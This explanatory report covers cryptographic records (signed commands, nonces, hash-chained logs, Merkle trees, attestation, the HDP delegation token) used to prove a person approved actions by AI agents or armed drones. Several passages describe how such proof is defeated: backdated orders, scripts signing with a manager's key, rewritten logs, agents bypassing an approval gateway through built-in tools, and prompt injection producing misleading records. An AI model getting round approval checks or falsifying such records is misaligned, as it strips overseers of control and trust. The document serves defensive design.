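# Tamper-evident records and attestation as proof that a human approved an action

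## The claim that a human approved, and the records offered as proof

An approval record is evidence that a person authorized an action before a machine carried it out. Armed forces record the attacks they make by remote control, and firms record who signed off a payment or a software release. The subject has widened since companies began using AI agents, which are programs built on language models that send email or run commands with little supervision. Governments and companies often promise that a person stays in charge of such machines, and they could offer approval records as proof. Most of the proposed records come from cryptography and computer security: signed commands, logs that reveal later changes, sealed recorders on weapons and consoles, and hardware that reports which software it is running.

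Promises that humans will make the decisions are easy to find. Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in a video about operations against Iran that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," according to DefenseScoop, a defence news site. He did not identify the AI systems his command was using.

States have spent more than a decade in Geneva discussing rules for lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The talks take place under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The chair of the treaty's expert group told a UN preparatory committee that the group had adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In November, the treaty's review conference gave experts two more years to develop an instrument, without deciding whether it would be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous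 weapons regulation* (2026).

An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), includes the principle that the use of these weapons needs "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It leaves the checking to each state, which must run its own internal investigations, and gives no outside body a role. By July 2026 the draft also required traceability. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states to keep that requirement.

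### What the claim contains

The claim to be proved is that a particular person, with the authority to do so, approved this action before it happened. A click from a shared login doesn't prove this, because nobody can tell which colleague clicked. Neither does a click by someone without that authority, or a signature added after the action.

What counts as approval is hard to define. A US Defense Department directive on autonomous weapons based its main distinction on whether a human operator had "selected" the target. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) objected that the directive did not make clear what selecting consists of. They asked whether the operator must move a cursor over the target, or could just say "Go" if only one target group was in play. They suggested that a treaty could require an unmistakable, affirmative act. This is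 the right requirement for anyone who wants a record, because no device can record a decision that leaves no outward trace.

Approval here means that a person authorizes one action, or a stated class of actions, before it happens, and the class can be wide. Gubrud and Altmann want a human decision for each use of force. Under the Geneva draft, a weapon still counts as autonomous when a human has set the parameters of its targets, so an officer who approved "any radar in this valley until noon" has approved a class of strikes, but not the strike on a given radar at 11:40.

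Commercial practice is looser. Zhao (2026) gives a worked example in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* in which one approval may cover several documents going to one recipient. Both readings are defensible, but problems arise when it is unclear which one a promise uses. Zhao proposes specifying four things before anyone opens a record: the policy and its version, the actions and period, the records and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. "A person approves every external email" then becomes the claim that whenever the agent mailed an attachment outside the firm in March, it complied with version 3 of policy P-7, which requires a person's prior approval. This claim is narrower because it omits emails without attachments, but an auditor can test it.

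### Who needs convincing, and why the actor's word falls short

The verifier is whoever must be convinced: a rival state, a treaty body, an auditor, a court or a customer. Rivals have the most to lose from a false assurance. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) describes a problem familiar from older arms control. A party that secretly keeps a banned weapon could use it to devastating effect against one that complied, and fear of this gives even the honest party a motive to cheat. The problem would be acute for a ban on autonomous weapons, because machines react within fractions of a second, and a side that waits for human operators may lose the target or its own systems against an equally capable enemy.

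A United Nations report of March 2021 alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers. Kallenborn's *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (2025) recounts that the head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied this use of the drone but acknowledged that Turkish platforms could field the technology. Without a trustworthy record of the engagement, such a dispute may never be settled. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) notes that public information does not always establish how far humans took part in individual attacks. Good records would also refute false accusations, which Gubrud and Altmann count among the reasons a state might volunteer for checks.

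A firm gives its assurances to customers and auditors rather than rivals, and a false one may be an honest mistake. Managers can sincerely believe that a person approves every payment when the agent can reach the bank without going through the approval screen. Auditors cannot rely much on that belief and need evidence that someone can actually obtain. Article 12 of the EU AI Act will also require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, from 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists and from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Zhao points out that the article does not specify which records would settle a given claim.

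### Why inspection in advance cannot settle it

Inspecting the machine before use is the obvious alternative to keeping records. It works for many weapons, but it may not distinguish a remotely controlled drone from an autonomous one, because the two can be the same aircraft. Gubrud and Altmann wrote that converting one into the other might be "as simple as throwing a (software) switch", and Kallenborn describes lethal autonomy as sometimes just a setting. If states banned every armed uncrewed vehicle, inspectors could look for bomb bays, machine guns and the hard points under a wing where missiles hang, much as they counted tanks under Cold War-era treaties. But around 40 countries already own armed drones, and Altmann sees no prospect that they will give them up, so any realistic ban would allow remotely controlled drones and forbid autonomous ones.

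Altmann expects that armed forces would refuse to let inspectors read their weapons' control software, because an inspection would expose too much. Even if inspectors did read it and found that the program waits for a human command before every shot, the owner could load a different version afterwards. A US commission on AI and national security concluded from difficulties like these that arms control of AI-enabled weapons is "currently technically unverifiable".

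That goes a little too far, because some physical signs are useful. Kallenborn observes that a drone without a specialized AI chip probably lacks autonomous capability, which an inspector can check by opening the drone. Gubrud and Altmann add that the most potent autonomous weapons would need large-scale testing, which a state would struggle to hide. These signs can clear a simple drone or expose a large secret programme, but they can't show that a drone with good sensors and a fast computer will wait for its operator's approval the next time it is used.

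Commercial agents have the same property, and here the setting is visible. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, describes a Manual mode in which the agent asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews actions instead of the user. The user can switch between the modes mid-session with a keyboard shortcut. Snowflake's *Permission modes* describes a similar picker in the data company's coding agent, Cortex Code, which lets the user switch between Default Approvals and Bypass Approvals at any time.

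The default mode can also change. Since version 2.1.283, Claude Code has started interactive sessions in auto mode by default on every plan, while earlier versions did so only on some plans. A customer on one of the other plans who had never chosen a mode could therefore stop being asked for approval after installing an update. Administrators can disable auto mode across an organization, which protects against a careless employee but reassures an outside verifier less, because the same administrators can enable it again. In Zhao's terms, a configuration can show what an agent could do, but only a record of the run shows what it did.

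Monitoring the actions in real time would avoid the problem, but no army would accept it because, as Altmann notes, it could give the enemy combat-relevant information. The remaining option is to gather evidence at the time for a verifier to examine later.

### Hash, signature, time stamp, log and attestation

A *hash* is a short code that a public procedure computes from a file. SHA-256, a common procedure, produces a 256-bit code whether the file is an hour of video or a one-line payment order. Changing a single bit of the file almost certainly changes the code. Recovering the file from the code is infeasible, unless the file is so short and predictable that someone can guess it and compare hashes. A state can therefore hand over the hash of a strike recording today, keep the recording secret, and release it a year later. If the hashes match, nobody has edited the recording in between.

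A *digital signature* is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message. Anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature shows that someone used the key, but it doesn't identify that person, who might be a thief or a colleague of the key's owner.

A *time stamp* is a record of when something happened according to some clock. Whoever controls the clock controls the time stamp, so a verifier will want a time stamp from a clock the actor cannot reset. The order of two time stamps often matters more than their exact values. For example, a command that caused a launch must have an earlier time stamp than the launch.

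A *log* is a running list of events, each usually with its time and the account or device involved. Designers can chain the entries by including in each one a hash of the previous entry. If someone later edits an entry, it will no longer match the hash stored in the next one.

*Attestation* is a signed statement by a hardware device about its identity and the software it is running. A security key or a weapons console might attest that it is a genuine unit of a certain model with unmodified software. Attestation does not show who is using the device.

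Hashes and chains make a record *tamper-evident*, which means that someone can still change it, but a verifier who holds an earlier hash can detect the change. Vendors often call their logs "tamper-proof", meaning that nobody can alter them, though almost nothing is tamper-proof in that sense. Gubrud and Altmann also call for "a tamper-proof system", but the seal they describe is tamper-evident. Neither property helps when nobody recorded the event.

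### From a person's judgment to the verifier

A chain connects a person's decision to someone else's belief that the person made it: the person's judgment, what the person was shown, the key or device used, the signed command, the executed action, the log entry, and the verifier.

**The drone strike.** An operator at a ground station watches video from an armed drone, along with other sensor data and perhaps a box that software has drawn around a vehicle. She judges that the vehicle is a military target. She has unlocked the console with a physical key that carries her identity code, and her commander, who is accountable for the decision, also has a key. When she presses the trigger, the console signs a command naming the drone and the target and sends it at 14:02:07. The drone fires at 14:02:09. The console and the drone each log the event. A device of the type Gubrud and Altmann call a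 glass box, which has an open design that inspectors can examine, stores only hashes and times. Months later, an inspector from a treaty organization asks for the full recording.

A firm's AI agent reads a supplier's invoice and prepares a transfer of €48,000. The finance manager compares the invoice with the order and judges that the money is due. Her approval screen shows the supplier's name, the amount, an account number and quite possibly a summary written by the agent. She signs in with a security key. An authorization server, the system that issues permissions, then records a signed grant for that amount to that account, and the bank makes the transfer. The agent, the server and the bank each keep a log, and the firm's auditor reads the logs at year end. Zhao describes the principle behind this arrangement as a common control, in which one person makes a payment, a different person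 approves it, and the approval has an independent record. When an agent makes the payment, the control works only if the agent cannot write the approval itself.

No record covers the whole chain in either case.

| Record | Where it helps | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Recording of the screen and controls | What the person was shown | Whether she understood it; whether the machine acted on her command |
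| Signature on the command or grant | The key used; the exact content signed | Who held the key; what she believed she was signing |
| Attestation by the console or security key | The device and its software | Who used the device, and why |
| Log kept by the actor | The sequence of recorded events | Events that never reached the log |
| Record kept by another party, such as the bank | The executed action | Whether a person decided on it |

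The records in these rows are much stronger evidence when they refer to the same action. In Zhao's constructed email case, an authorization server recorded at 10:02:11 that a named user had approved sending a particular attachment to a particular recipient. At 10:02:15 the firm's mail gateway delivered an attachment with the same hash to the same address. The agent's own log matched both. If the grant had been only for "send email", the time and the user would still have matched, but nobody could have told whether she approved that attachment or another one.

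The chain of evidence is weak at its start, because a verifier can read a signed command but has nothing comparable for the human judgment behind it. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult even to prove that a command was the action of a particular person, and claim only that an evidence trail can make forgery hard. A camera can record what the operator saw, but prompts can be thin. An example Anthropic gives from Claude Code shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command, and four possible answers, two of which approve the command and also reduce later questions. Whether a person who picks one of them has exercised meaningful human control, the disputed standard that a decision must really be the person's own, depends on information, time and the power to refuse, and a log of the click doesn't record any of these.

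## What a valid operator signature proves

The signed command is the link in the chain that outsiders can check most easily. A valid signature makes it almost certain that someone used a particular secret key to sign a particular message. Whether it also shows that a person approved the action depends partly on what the message contained.

### Signing one payment

Suppose the finance manager in the earlier example signs the transfer itself instead of only signing in. Her approval software writes a message, addressed to the firm's bank, to pay €48,000 to account 7731 for invoice 311. The message includes the random number 5f3a91 and is valid until 10:05. The software puts the fields in a fixed order and format because the bank must check exactly the bytes she signed. Her device then computes a signature from the message and her secret key.

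Before it pays, the bank checks the signature against the message with her public key. It also checks that the time is before 10:05 and that it has never accepted the number 5f3a91. Finally, it compares the transfer it is about to make with the one in the message.

Engineers call the random number a *nonce*, and it prevents replay. Without it, anyone who copied the message could send it again, and the bank would pay twice because the signature would be valid both times. An expiry time alone leaves a few minutes in which a copy still works. A nonce alone would be enough, but the bank would have to store every number it had ever seen. With both, the bank can delete a number once its message has expired.

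Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, describes a working system of this kind, a gateway between users and their AI agents. The user's software computes a code from the user's identity, the session, a hash of the user's message, a nonce and the time. By default, the gateway rejects anything more than 300 seconds old. Kodathala tried eight attacks on 15 language models, and the models evaluated in full refused between 38% and 100% of them. With the gateway, no attack succeeded on any model.

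The developer ran these tests, and they cover only actions that pass through the gateway. When Kodathala left the built-in tools of two agent programs switched on, the model used those tools and never called the gateway. The check therefore belongs in the machine that carries out the action, such as the bank's server or the drone, or in something that machine needs in order to act.

A signature protects only what is in the signed message. If the message omits the amount, a thief who intercepts it can turn €48,000 into €480,000 and the signature will still be valid. If it omits the account number, the thief can redirect the money. A drone that accepts a signed "fire" command with no target in it will attack whatever coordinates arrive alongside. If the command doesn't name the drone, every other drone that trusts the same key may obey it too.

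*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens in ordinary software. Agents often carry an access token, a digital pass that works for many transactions. An attacker who finds one in a log file or crash report can use it to make a new, larger payment. The paper recommends a short-lived transaction token that fixes details such as the amount, so that the token fails if anyone changes them.

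It is easy to miss what a signature leaves out. In the standard for signing web requests, a sender can sign the "request target", which typically covers only the path after the server's name. A signature on "/invoices/311" alone would be equally valid for reading or deleting the invoice, on either the test server or the live one. To prevent this, the sender also has to sign the method and the server name.

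Naming a military target is harder than naming a bank account. Suppose the signed command refers to "track 17", a label that the tracking software gave to a moving truck. If the software then confuses the truck with another vehicle, the drone will strike the wrong one under a valid signature. If the command gives coordinates instead, the truck may drive off and a bus may stop in its place. A command could contain both the label and the coordinates, together with a hash of the image on the operator's screen, which would at least let an investigator compare the image with the strike.

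### Three claims behind one signature

Someone who offers a valid signature as proof of approval is usually making three claims at once:

1. This key signed this message.
2. The named person used the key.
3. The person intended the effect that followed.

Mathematically, a valid signature shows only that the finance manager's key signed the record. Whether she used the key herself depends on where she keeps it, who knows her PIN and whether the device checks that someone is present. Whether she intended this payment depends on what she saw and understood.

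In security engineering, *non-repudiation* means evidence that stops someone from credibly denying that they authorized or did something. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) distinguish two levels of it in their review of the field, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. Key-holder non-repudiation, which they consider reliably achievable, proves that the holder of a private key produced the signature. Intent non-repudiation, which they call an open problem, would also prove that the person understood and intended the specific effect. The gap is especially wide for AI agents, because the person approves a task and a language model works out the actions. The model's reasoning leaves no cryptographic record connecting the approved task to those actions.

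They also say that more cryptography cannot close the gap. Ed25519, a widely used signature method, always produces the same signature from the same key and message. The signature would therefore be identical whether the manager read the invoice twice, clicked while on the phone, or had her key stolen and used by a thief. No later calculation can tell these cases apart, because the difference is not in the data. A firm could ask her to type a reason for the payment and sign that too. This would be useful, but an investigator would still be relying on the reason she gave, because the signature would show only that nobody had altered it.

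Surapani and colleagues see two ways to narrow the gap: ask a person again before each consequential action, or prove formally that the action falls within the original instruction. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes a method of the formal kind. The agent attaches a proof that its action satisfies a written policy, and the method turns each condition in the policy into a number that is zero when the condition holds and positive when it fails. "A equals B" becomes (A − B)², "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. The policy "pay €48,000 to account 7731" then becomes

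(amount − 48,000)² + (account − 7731)²

which is zero only if both the amount and the account are right. A short cryptographic proof can convince the bank that the total is zero, even if the bank distrusts the agent.

Gabbay notes that such a proof does not show that the policy is right. If the manager wants to pay only for chairs that have arrived, but the policy mentions only the invoice, the agent can prove that it followed the policy even if it paid for chairs that never came. The method is still valuable where people can write down exactly what they want, but for most tasks they give to agents, writing that down is the hard part.

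### The Human Delegation Provenance protocol

When one agent passes work to another, the agent that finally sends the money may have no way of knowing whether a person requested the payment. The Human Delegation Provenance protocol (HDP) is meant to carry the person's approval along the chain. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) describes version 0.1, which the New Zealand company Helixar publishes. Dalugoda has submitted the protocol as an individual draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards.

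The approval is a token, a small file that travels with the task. Its header contains an identifier, the times of issue and expiry, and a session identifier. A "principal" field names the person who gave the approval. The "scope" field contains the instruction in ordinary language, the class of data involved, and whether the agent may use the network or store data. It can also list permitted tools and limit how many times the task may pass from one agent to another.

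The issuer signs all of this once, producing the root signature. Each participating agent then adds an entry, or *hop*, with its name, the time and a summary of its action. Each hop's signature covers the root signature, all earlier hops and their signatures, and the hop itself. If someone later deletes the second hop, the signatures on all later hops fail.

An agent that receives the token makes seven checks, in this order:

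1. The protocol version is right.
2. The token has not expired.
3. The root signature is valid.
4. The hops are numbered without gaps or duplicates.
5. The signature on every hop is valid.
6. The chain is no longer than the person allowed.
7. The token belongs to the current session.

These checks require only the issuer's public key, the session identifier and a clock, so the agent can make them offline.

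Dalugoda acknowledges the protocol's main limits. In version 0.1 the issuer's key signs every hop, so a hop's signature shows that the issuer recorded the hop, not that the named agent performed it. Separate keys for agents are planned for version 0.2. The protocol also records the scope without enforcing it, so all seven checks can still succeed if the scope mentions a flight to Tokyo and an agent buys a watch. A malicious instruction hidden in a web page could also lead a genuine agent to add a genuine hop with a misleading summary, and the protocol would not detect it.

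The evidence about the person is also weaker because the signing key belongs to the issuer. If the issuer is a company server, a valid root signature proves only that the server named the finance manager as the approver. The company cannot easily deny issuing the token, but she can still deny having approved the action, and the token does not show who is right. Surapani and colleagues say HDP provides key-holder non-repudiation for each hop, but this overstates what version 0.1 does, since it binds only the issuer.

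The seven checks also don't detect whether a token has already been used. Dalugoda acknowledges that a stolen token still works within its original session until it expires, by default after 24 hours. That risk may be acceptable for a research task with many steps, but a payment also needs a single-use number.

According to Dalugoda, the *2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of deployed agent systems, found that only one of 30, ChatGPT Agent, used any form of cryptographic request signing. Even a signed request may show only which software sent it and give no evidence about a person. In a 2026 industry survey that Surapani and colleagues cite, 28% of organizations could trace their agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments.

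### A confirmation is weaker than a grant

AI agents often show a box asking the user whether to go ahead, and a click on "yes" is a confirmation. The agent's own software draws the box, so an attacker who has taken over that software can make it report a "yes" that nobody gave. A grant, by contrast, is a permission that an authorization server records separately from the agent.

In their July 2026 draft, Kasselman and colleagues state that a confirmation in the agent's interface does not count as authorization by itself, and that the agent must tie it to a grant from the server. They suggest that the agent ask the server for permission and that the server then notify the manager on her phone. She approves or refuses in an authenticator app, and the agent never handles her credentials. If she approves, the server issues a token that names both her and the agent, and the bank can check it.

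The signature is much better evidence than the click because the agent can't produce it. How much it proves still depends on the request that reached the phone. A notification that read only "The payments agent requests access" would leave the same doubt about what the operator approved as the bare "send email" grant in Zhao's example.

The standards for this are unfinished. An IETF working group has adopted the text by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own draft, draft-ietf-wimse-aims, so the details may change. One known gap is that the existing phone protocol doesn't fit an agent that discovers mid-task that it needs permission. *Assembly Required*, an article from IDPro, an association of digital identity professionals, reports that this gap has already led to another draft.

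### How broad a grant can be

Surapani and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to "book the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday". One agent passes the job to another, which finds a flight for $847 and charges the user's card, within a limit of $1,500. The user clearly approved something, but she didn't know about the $847 fare at the time.

Like the officer who approved any radar in the valley, she approved a class of actions, and something else chose among them. "A human approved" can still be true when some choice remains, since it doesn't matter whether the bank pays invoice 311 at 10:03 or 10:04. A sensible rule is that the phrase stops being true of each action once the grant leaves open something that matters to the verifier. For the flight, this might be the airline or the price. For a strike, the choice of vehicle always matters, and the time may too, since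 an approval to fire at a particular truck at any point before noon would cover firing when a school bus is beside it.

Payment systems already have to separate these cases. In the version of the Agent Payments Protocol that Google announced in September 2025, a shopper who is present signs a "cart mandate" with the exact items and price. A shopper who will be away signs an "intent mandate" in advance, with conditions such as a price limit, and the agent completes the purchase when it finds a match. Only the cart mandate's signature supports the claim that a person approved that particular purchase. The protocol also has a payment mandate that can indicate to the card network whether the shopper was present, so the network doesn't have to guess which kind of approval it has.

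Limiting the size of each action does not limit the total. A grant that allows payments of up to €50,000 each, with no overall cap, allows a hundred such payments, or €5 million. Kodathala concedes that a series of individually permitted actions can add up to something nobody wanted. For payments, it is easy to cap the total or the number of actions. It is much harder to limit what an agent could learn by combining many permitted searches, and Surapani and colleagues found no mechanism that ties such combinations to the original task.

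### Two people, or M of N

Important actions often need more than one approver. Under a two-person rule, the machine acts only if two designated people approve. M-of-N approval generalizes this by requiring any M people from a group of N, such as three of five directors.

Requiring more than one signature can greatly reduce the risk of misuse. If each key has a 1% chance of being misused, and the misuses are independent, the chance that two required keys are both misused is 1 in 10,000. If any three of five keys are enough to approve an action, the chance that at least three are misused is about 1 in 100,000. But independence is a generous assumption. Two officers may use the same console, or the second may approve because the first did. If both read the same wrong summary on their screens, the second signature adds very little.

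The record also has to show that both people approved the same thing. In HDP, the first person issues a token and the second issues another that refers to it. A verifier checks each token, the link between them, and their shared session. These checks do not compare the tokens' scopes, so one person could approve €10,000 and the other €100,000. The same link can also mark a token that replaces an earlier one, so an auditor would need to know whether the second person joined the first approval or replaced it. It would be safer for both people to sign the same message.

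Dalugoda plans to add M-of-N approval in version 0.2, using threshold signatures, in which at least M of the N key holders together produce one signature. Many such schemes do not reveal which key holders took part. One combined signature is enough for a machine that only has to decide whether to act, but an investigator who wants names would need a separate signature from each approver.

Permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons, provide strong control without giving outsiders any proof. The United States began fitting them in the early 1960s, partly out of concern about weapons stationed with allies in Europe. The lock keeps the weapon from arming until someone enters the right code, so a rogue crew or a thief can't readily use it. The owner therefore has good reason to believe that nobody will use the weapon without a release from higher authority.

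A rival gains very little from a code lock on a weapon, because the rival cannot inspect the lock, does not know the code, and would see no difference if the owner had set every code to zeros. If the owner revealed the code after a detonation, this would show only that the owner knew its own code, not who entered it or on whose orders. A digital signature is better in one respect, because a rival can check it with a public key without learning the secret key. But the owner could still have given the secret key to anyone, including a computer.

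### Four doubtful approvals

Some arrangements produce a perfectly valid signature and a bad record of approval.

If six operators share one console key, any of them can deny approving a strike by pointing to the other five. A secret can also be shared less visibly. Kodathala's gateway uses a code that depends on a secret that both the user and the gateway hold, so the gateway could compute the same code itself. This is adequate inside a firm that trusts its gateway, but it would not convince a court that suspected the firm of inventing the approval.

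A manager might give her key to a script that signs every payment request under €5,000. The bank would then hold her valid signature on each payment, including those made while she slept, although she approved only the rule. An accurate record would have the rule signed with her key and the payments signed with the script's own key. If the script uses her key, a verifier can't distinguish the payments she approved herself from those the script signed. Very fast replies suggest a script, but anyone can add a random delay. Some devices therefore require a touch for each signature.

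A blanket approval in the morning is more defensible, since the right person uses her own key. At 8:00 the manager signs "pay all supplier invoices that arrive today", and at 15:40 the agent pays one that arrived at 15:38. If the firm promises that a person approves each payment, that promise is false, because the invoice had not arrived when she signed. If she had instead signed a list of twelve invoices with their hashes, she would have approved all twelve with one click. She may also want to withdraw her approval. Surapani and colleagues found no standard way to withdraw an agent's authority partway through a task, and HDP avoids central registries, so a token she regrets at 9:00 can keep passing the checks until the session ends or the token expires.

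Backdating is the hardest form of deception to detect from the signature alone. After a drone strike that killed civilians, an officer could write the missing order at 16:30, date it 14:02:07 and sign it with the proper key. This cannot happen if the drone really refuses unsigned commands, but a rival has only the owner's word that it does. Requiring each command to include a random number from the drone would rule out orders signed in advance, but not backdating, because the owner can copy an old number into a new order.

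It would help if someone outside the owner's control held a hash of the command, time-stamped by their own clock. Ideally they would receive it before the launch, though an army may not be able to reach an outside clock in the two seconds between the command and the launch. A hash deposited ten minutes later would still rule out an order invented later that evening.

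## How a log reveals later changes

An army or a firm that keeps its approvals in a log can deposit a single hash with an outsider to cover all of them, instead of a separate hash for each one.

### Building a chain

A hash chain links each entry to the one before. If X₂ is the content of entry 2 and C₁ is the code of entry 1, the code of entry 2 is

C₂ = hash(C₁, X₂)

and every later entry follows the same rule. A firm's log of payment approvals might begin like this, with invented codes much shorter than real ones:

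| Entry | Content | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14, manager approves €2,300 to account 5120 | a41c |
| 2 | 10:02, manager approves €48,000 to account 7731 | 09be |
| 3 | 10:40, manager approves €760 to account 2204 | e7d2 |
| 4 | 11:25, manager approves €9,000 to account 5120 | b863 |

If an employee later changes €48,000 to €4,800 in entry 2, a verifier who recomputes the codes will still get a41c for entry 1 but will get a different code for entry 2, such as 5d10 instead of 09be. If the employee replaces 09be with 5d10, entry 2 will match, but entry 3 will not, because its code was computed from 09be.

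The employee can repair entry 3 in the same way, and then each later entry, until every code in the log is correct again. He needs no secret to do this, because anyone can compute a hash, and a laptop could redo a million entries in seconds. A chain that never leaves its owner's control therefore reveals only careless edits.

The remedy is to give the latest code to someone else. A *checkpoint* is the latest code together with the number of entries so far, and the owner usually signs it. If the auditor received "4 entries, b863" at noon, she can see that the employee's rewritten chain ends in a different code, and he cannot feasibly find other entries that lead to b863. Without the signature, the firm could claim that the auditor wrote the code down wrongly.

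A checkpoint protects only the entries that came before it. If the employee had made his change at 11:30, the auditor would have received a valid code for the altered log. A firm that sends checkpoints once a week has up to a week to rewrite an approval before a checkpoint covers it.

### A tree of eight approvals

Checking one entry in a long chain is slow. To compare entry 2 with a checkpoint, the auditor needs something from every entry between them, because each code depends on the one before. A *Merkle tree*, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids this by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing the pairs of hashes, until only one hash is left. For eight approvals it looks like this:

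```
                    root
                 /        \
           h1234            h5678
           /   \            /   \
        h12     h34      h56     h78
        / \     / \      / \     / \
      h1   h2 h3   h4  h5   h6 h7   h8
```

Here h2 is the hash of approval 2, h12 is the hash of h1 and h2 together, and so on up to the root. A checkpoint contains the root instead of the latest code.

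Suppose the auditor has the root and wants to know whether the €48,000 approval, number 2, is in the log. The firm gives her the approval and three hashes: h1, h34 and h5678. She then does four calculations:

1. She hashes the approval to get h2.
2. She hashes h1 and h2 to get h12.
3. She hashes h12 and h34 to get h1234.
4. She hashes h1234 and h5678, and compares the result with her root.

If they match, the approval is in the log exactly as the firm showed it to her. This is an *inclusion proof*. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of sixteen approvals requires four hashes and a log of 80 million requires 27.

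Without a further precaution, a dishonest owner could present the two hashes that make up h12 as an entry and "prove" that this entry is in the log. Real systems prevent this by marking entries and pairs of hashes differently. For example, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021), a specification for public logs, puts a 0 byte before each entry and a 1 byte before each pair of hashes.

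In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) tested a prototype on a log of 80 million events. The prototype needed 3,100 bytes to prove that a randomly chosen event was in the log. A plain chain would have needed about 800 MB, roughly 260,000 times as much. The 800 MB figure is an estimate, based on a 20-byte hash for each of the 40 million events that follow a random event on average. The prototype's proof is longer than the 27 hashes needed for the path to the chosen event, partly because it can also include the path to the newest event.

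The prototype added 1,750 events per second on one processor core. People cannot approve payments nearly that fast, so such a log can keep up with their approvals.

### Checking that the log only grew

An inclusion proof covers only one version of the log. The auditor also needs a *consistency proof*, which shows that today's log is yesterday's log with new entries added at the end.

Suppose the log had six approvals at her last checkpoint, so its root was the hash of h1234 and h56. The log now has eight, and the firm sends her h1234, h56 and h78. She hashes the first two together, which must give her old root. She then hashes h56 with h78 to get h5678, and h1234 with h5678, which must give the new root. If both match, the first six approvals have not changed, and she has not had to read any of them.

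Crosby and Wallach stress that somebody has to ask for these proofs. If the owner knows that nobody will ever check a particular checkpoint, he can alter the entries it covers undetected. Auditors can check a random sample of checkpoints and will almost certainly catch an owner who tampers regularly, eventually.

Their tree can also prove that a search left nothing out. Suppose each hash in the tree comes with the largest payment beneath it, and the auditor asks for every approval above €40,000. If the largest payment under h5678 is €9,000, she can skip the four approvals beneath it. The root covers these amounts too, so the firm can't change them later. But the firm could enter a falsely small amount when it first stores a large payment, and the auditor would discover this only by opening that entry. The proof also doesn't cover any approvals the firm never recorded in the log.

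Developers have begun to use these trees for AI agents. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes a program for personal computers that logs an agent's actions and can hold some of them until a person approves. In a log of 10,000 entries, an inclusion proof takes 448 bytes (14 hashes of 32 bytes each). Zhang designed the log to resist a misbehaving agent but concedes that it does not yet resist the computer's owner, who can use the employee's trick of stopping the program, editing the stored entries and rebuilding the tree. This weakness matters because the owner is often the person whose approval is in question.

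### Keys that change after every entry

A machine that is often offline, such as a console in the field, may be unable to send a checkpoint for hours. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes a log that protects its earlier entries even if someone takes over the machine in the meantime. Cryptographers call this property *forward security*.

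The console and a trusted machine elsewhere start with the same secret key, A₀. The console chains its entries and attaches to each one a code that only someone with the current key can compute. It then hashes the key to get the next one and erases the old key:

A₁ = hash(A₀), A₂ = hash(A₁), and so on.

Suppose an intruder takes over the console after entry 500. He finds the key for entry 501 and can compute all later keys, but he cannot run the hash backwards to get the key for entry 212, so he cannot produce a matching code if he edits that entry. The trusted machine still has A₀, so it can compute every key and will find the mismatch when the console next connects.

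The intruder can also delete entries, since no calculation can prevent that, but he can't make valid replacements for them. He also can't cut the log short and pass it off as complete, because the console writes a closing entry when it finishes a log, and he would need an erased key to write one at an earlier point. Schneier and Kelsey mention a cruder protection that does prevent deletion. Cliff Stoll, who tracked an intruder through computer networks in the 1980s, attached a printer to a networked computer.

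The scheme assumes that the console really erased its old keys. That is reasonable if the threat is a hacker who breaks in on Tuesday and wants to change Monday's approvals, but not if the threat is the army that owns the console, which could have kept A₀ from the start and used it to rewrite the whole log. Whoever runs the trusted machine could do the same. A rival state or a court should therefore treat such a log as protection against intruders and still ask for outside checkpoints.

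### Records that someone could guess

Log owners often want to share hashes without revealing the records, but this is unsafe when the records are as predictable as approvals. Suppose a firm has ten managers, a thousand supplier accounts and payments in whole euros up to €100,000. That makes a billion possible approvals, and an ordinary computer can hash them all within minutes and find the one that matches the shared hash.

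Merkle trees make this worse, because the proof for approval 2 includes the hash of approval 1. An auditor allowed to see only one payment could use that hash to work out the payment next to it.

Adding a long random number to each record before hashing it prevents people from identifying the record by hashing guesses. With 128 random bits, nobody can try all the possibilities. The firm stores the number with the record and reveals both when a verifier is entitled to see them. The firm can't use the number to substitute a different approval, because it cannot feasibly find another approval and number with the same hash. Each record needs its own number, since otherwise revealing one record would let people guess the rest.

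The firm also has to keep these numbers safe. If it loses one, the verifier can no longer match the record to its hash, and she cannot tell whether the firm lost the number or is refusing to provide it. Valsorda gives a similar warning in *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, a guide to running a public log of encryption keys. That log contains only hashes, and the operator must store each key before logging its hash, because losing a key would look the same as hiding a malicious one.

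### What a time stamp shows

Owners who do not want to rely on one auditor can publish their checkpoints. Crosby and Wallach suggest printing the latest root in a newspaper at regular intervals. Some owners instead put it on a blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers maintain together. The published root is called an *anchor*, and one anchor can cover thousands of approvals.

An anchor shows that a record existed by a certain time. If Monday's newspaper prints a root that covers the €48,000 approval, the record of that approval was written by Monday, though it could be much older. In *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, Brömme (2026) proposes anchoring records of AI agents, without reporting any tests, and notes that an anchor does not show the exact time of an approval or that the approval caused a payment.

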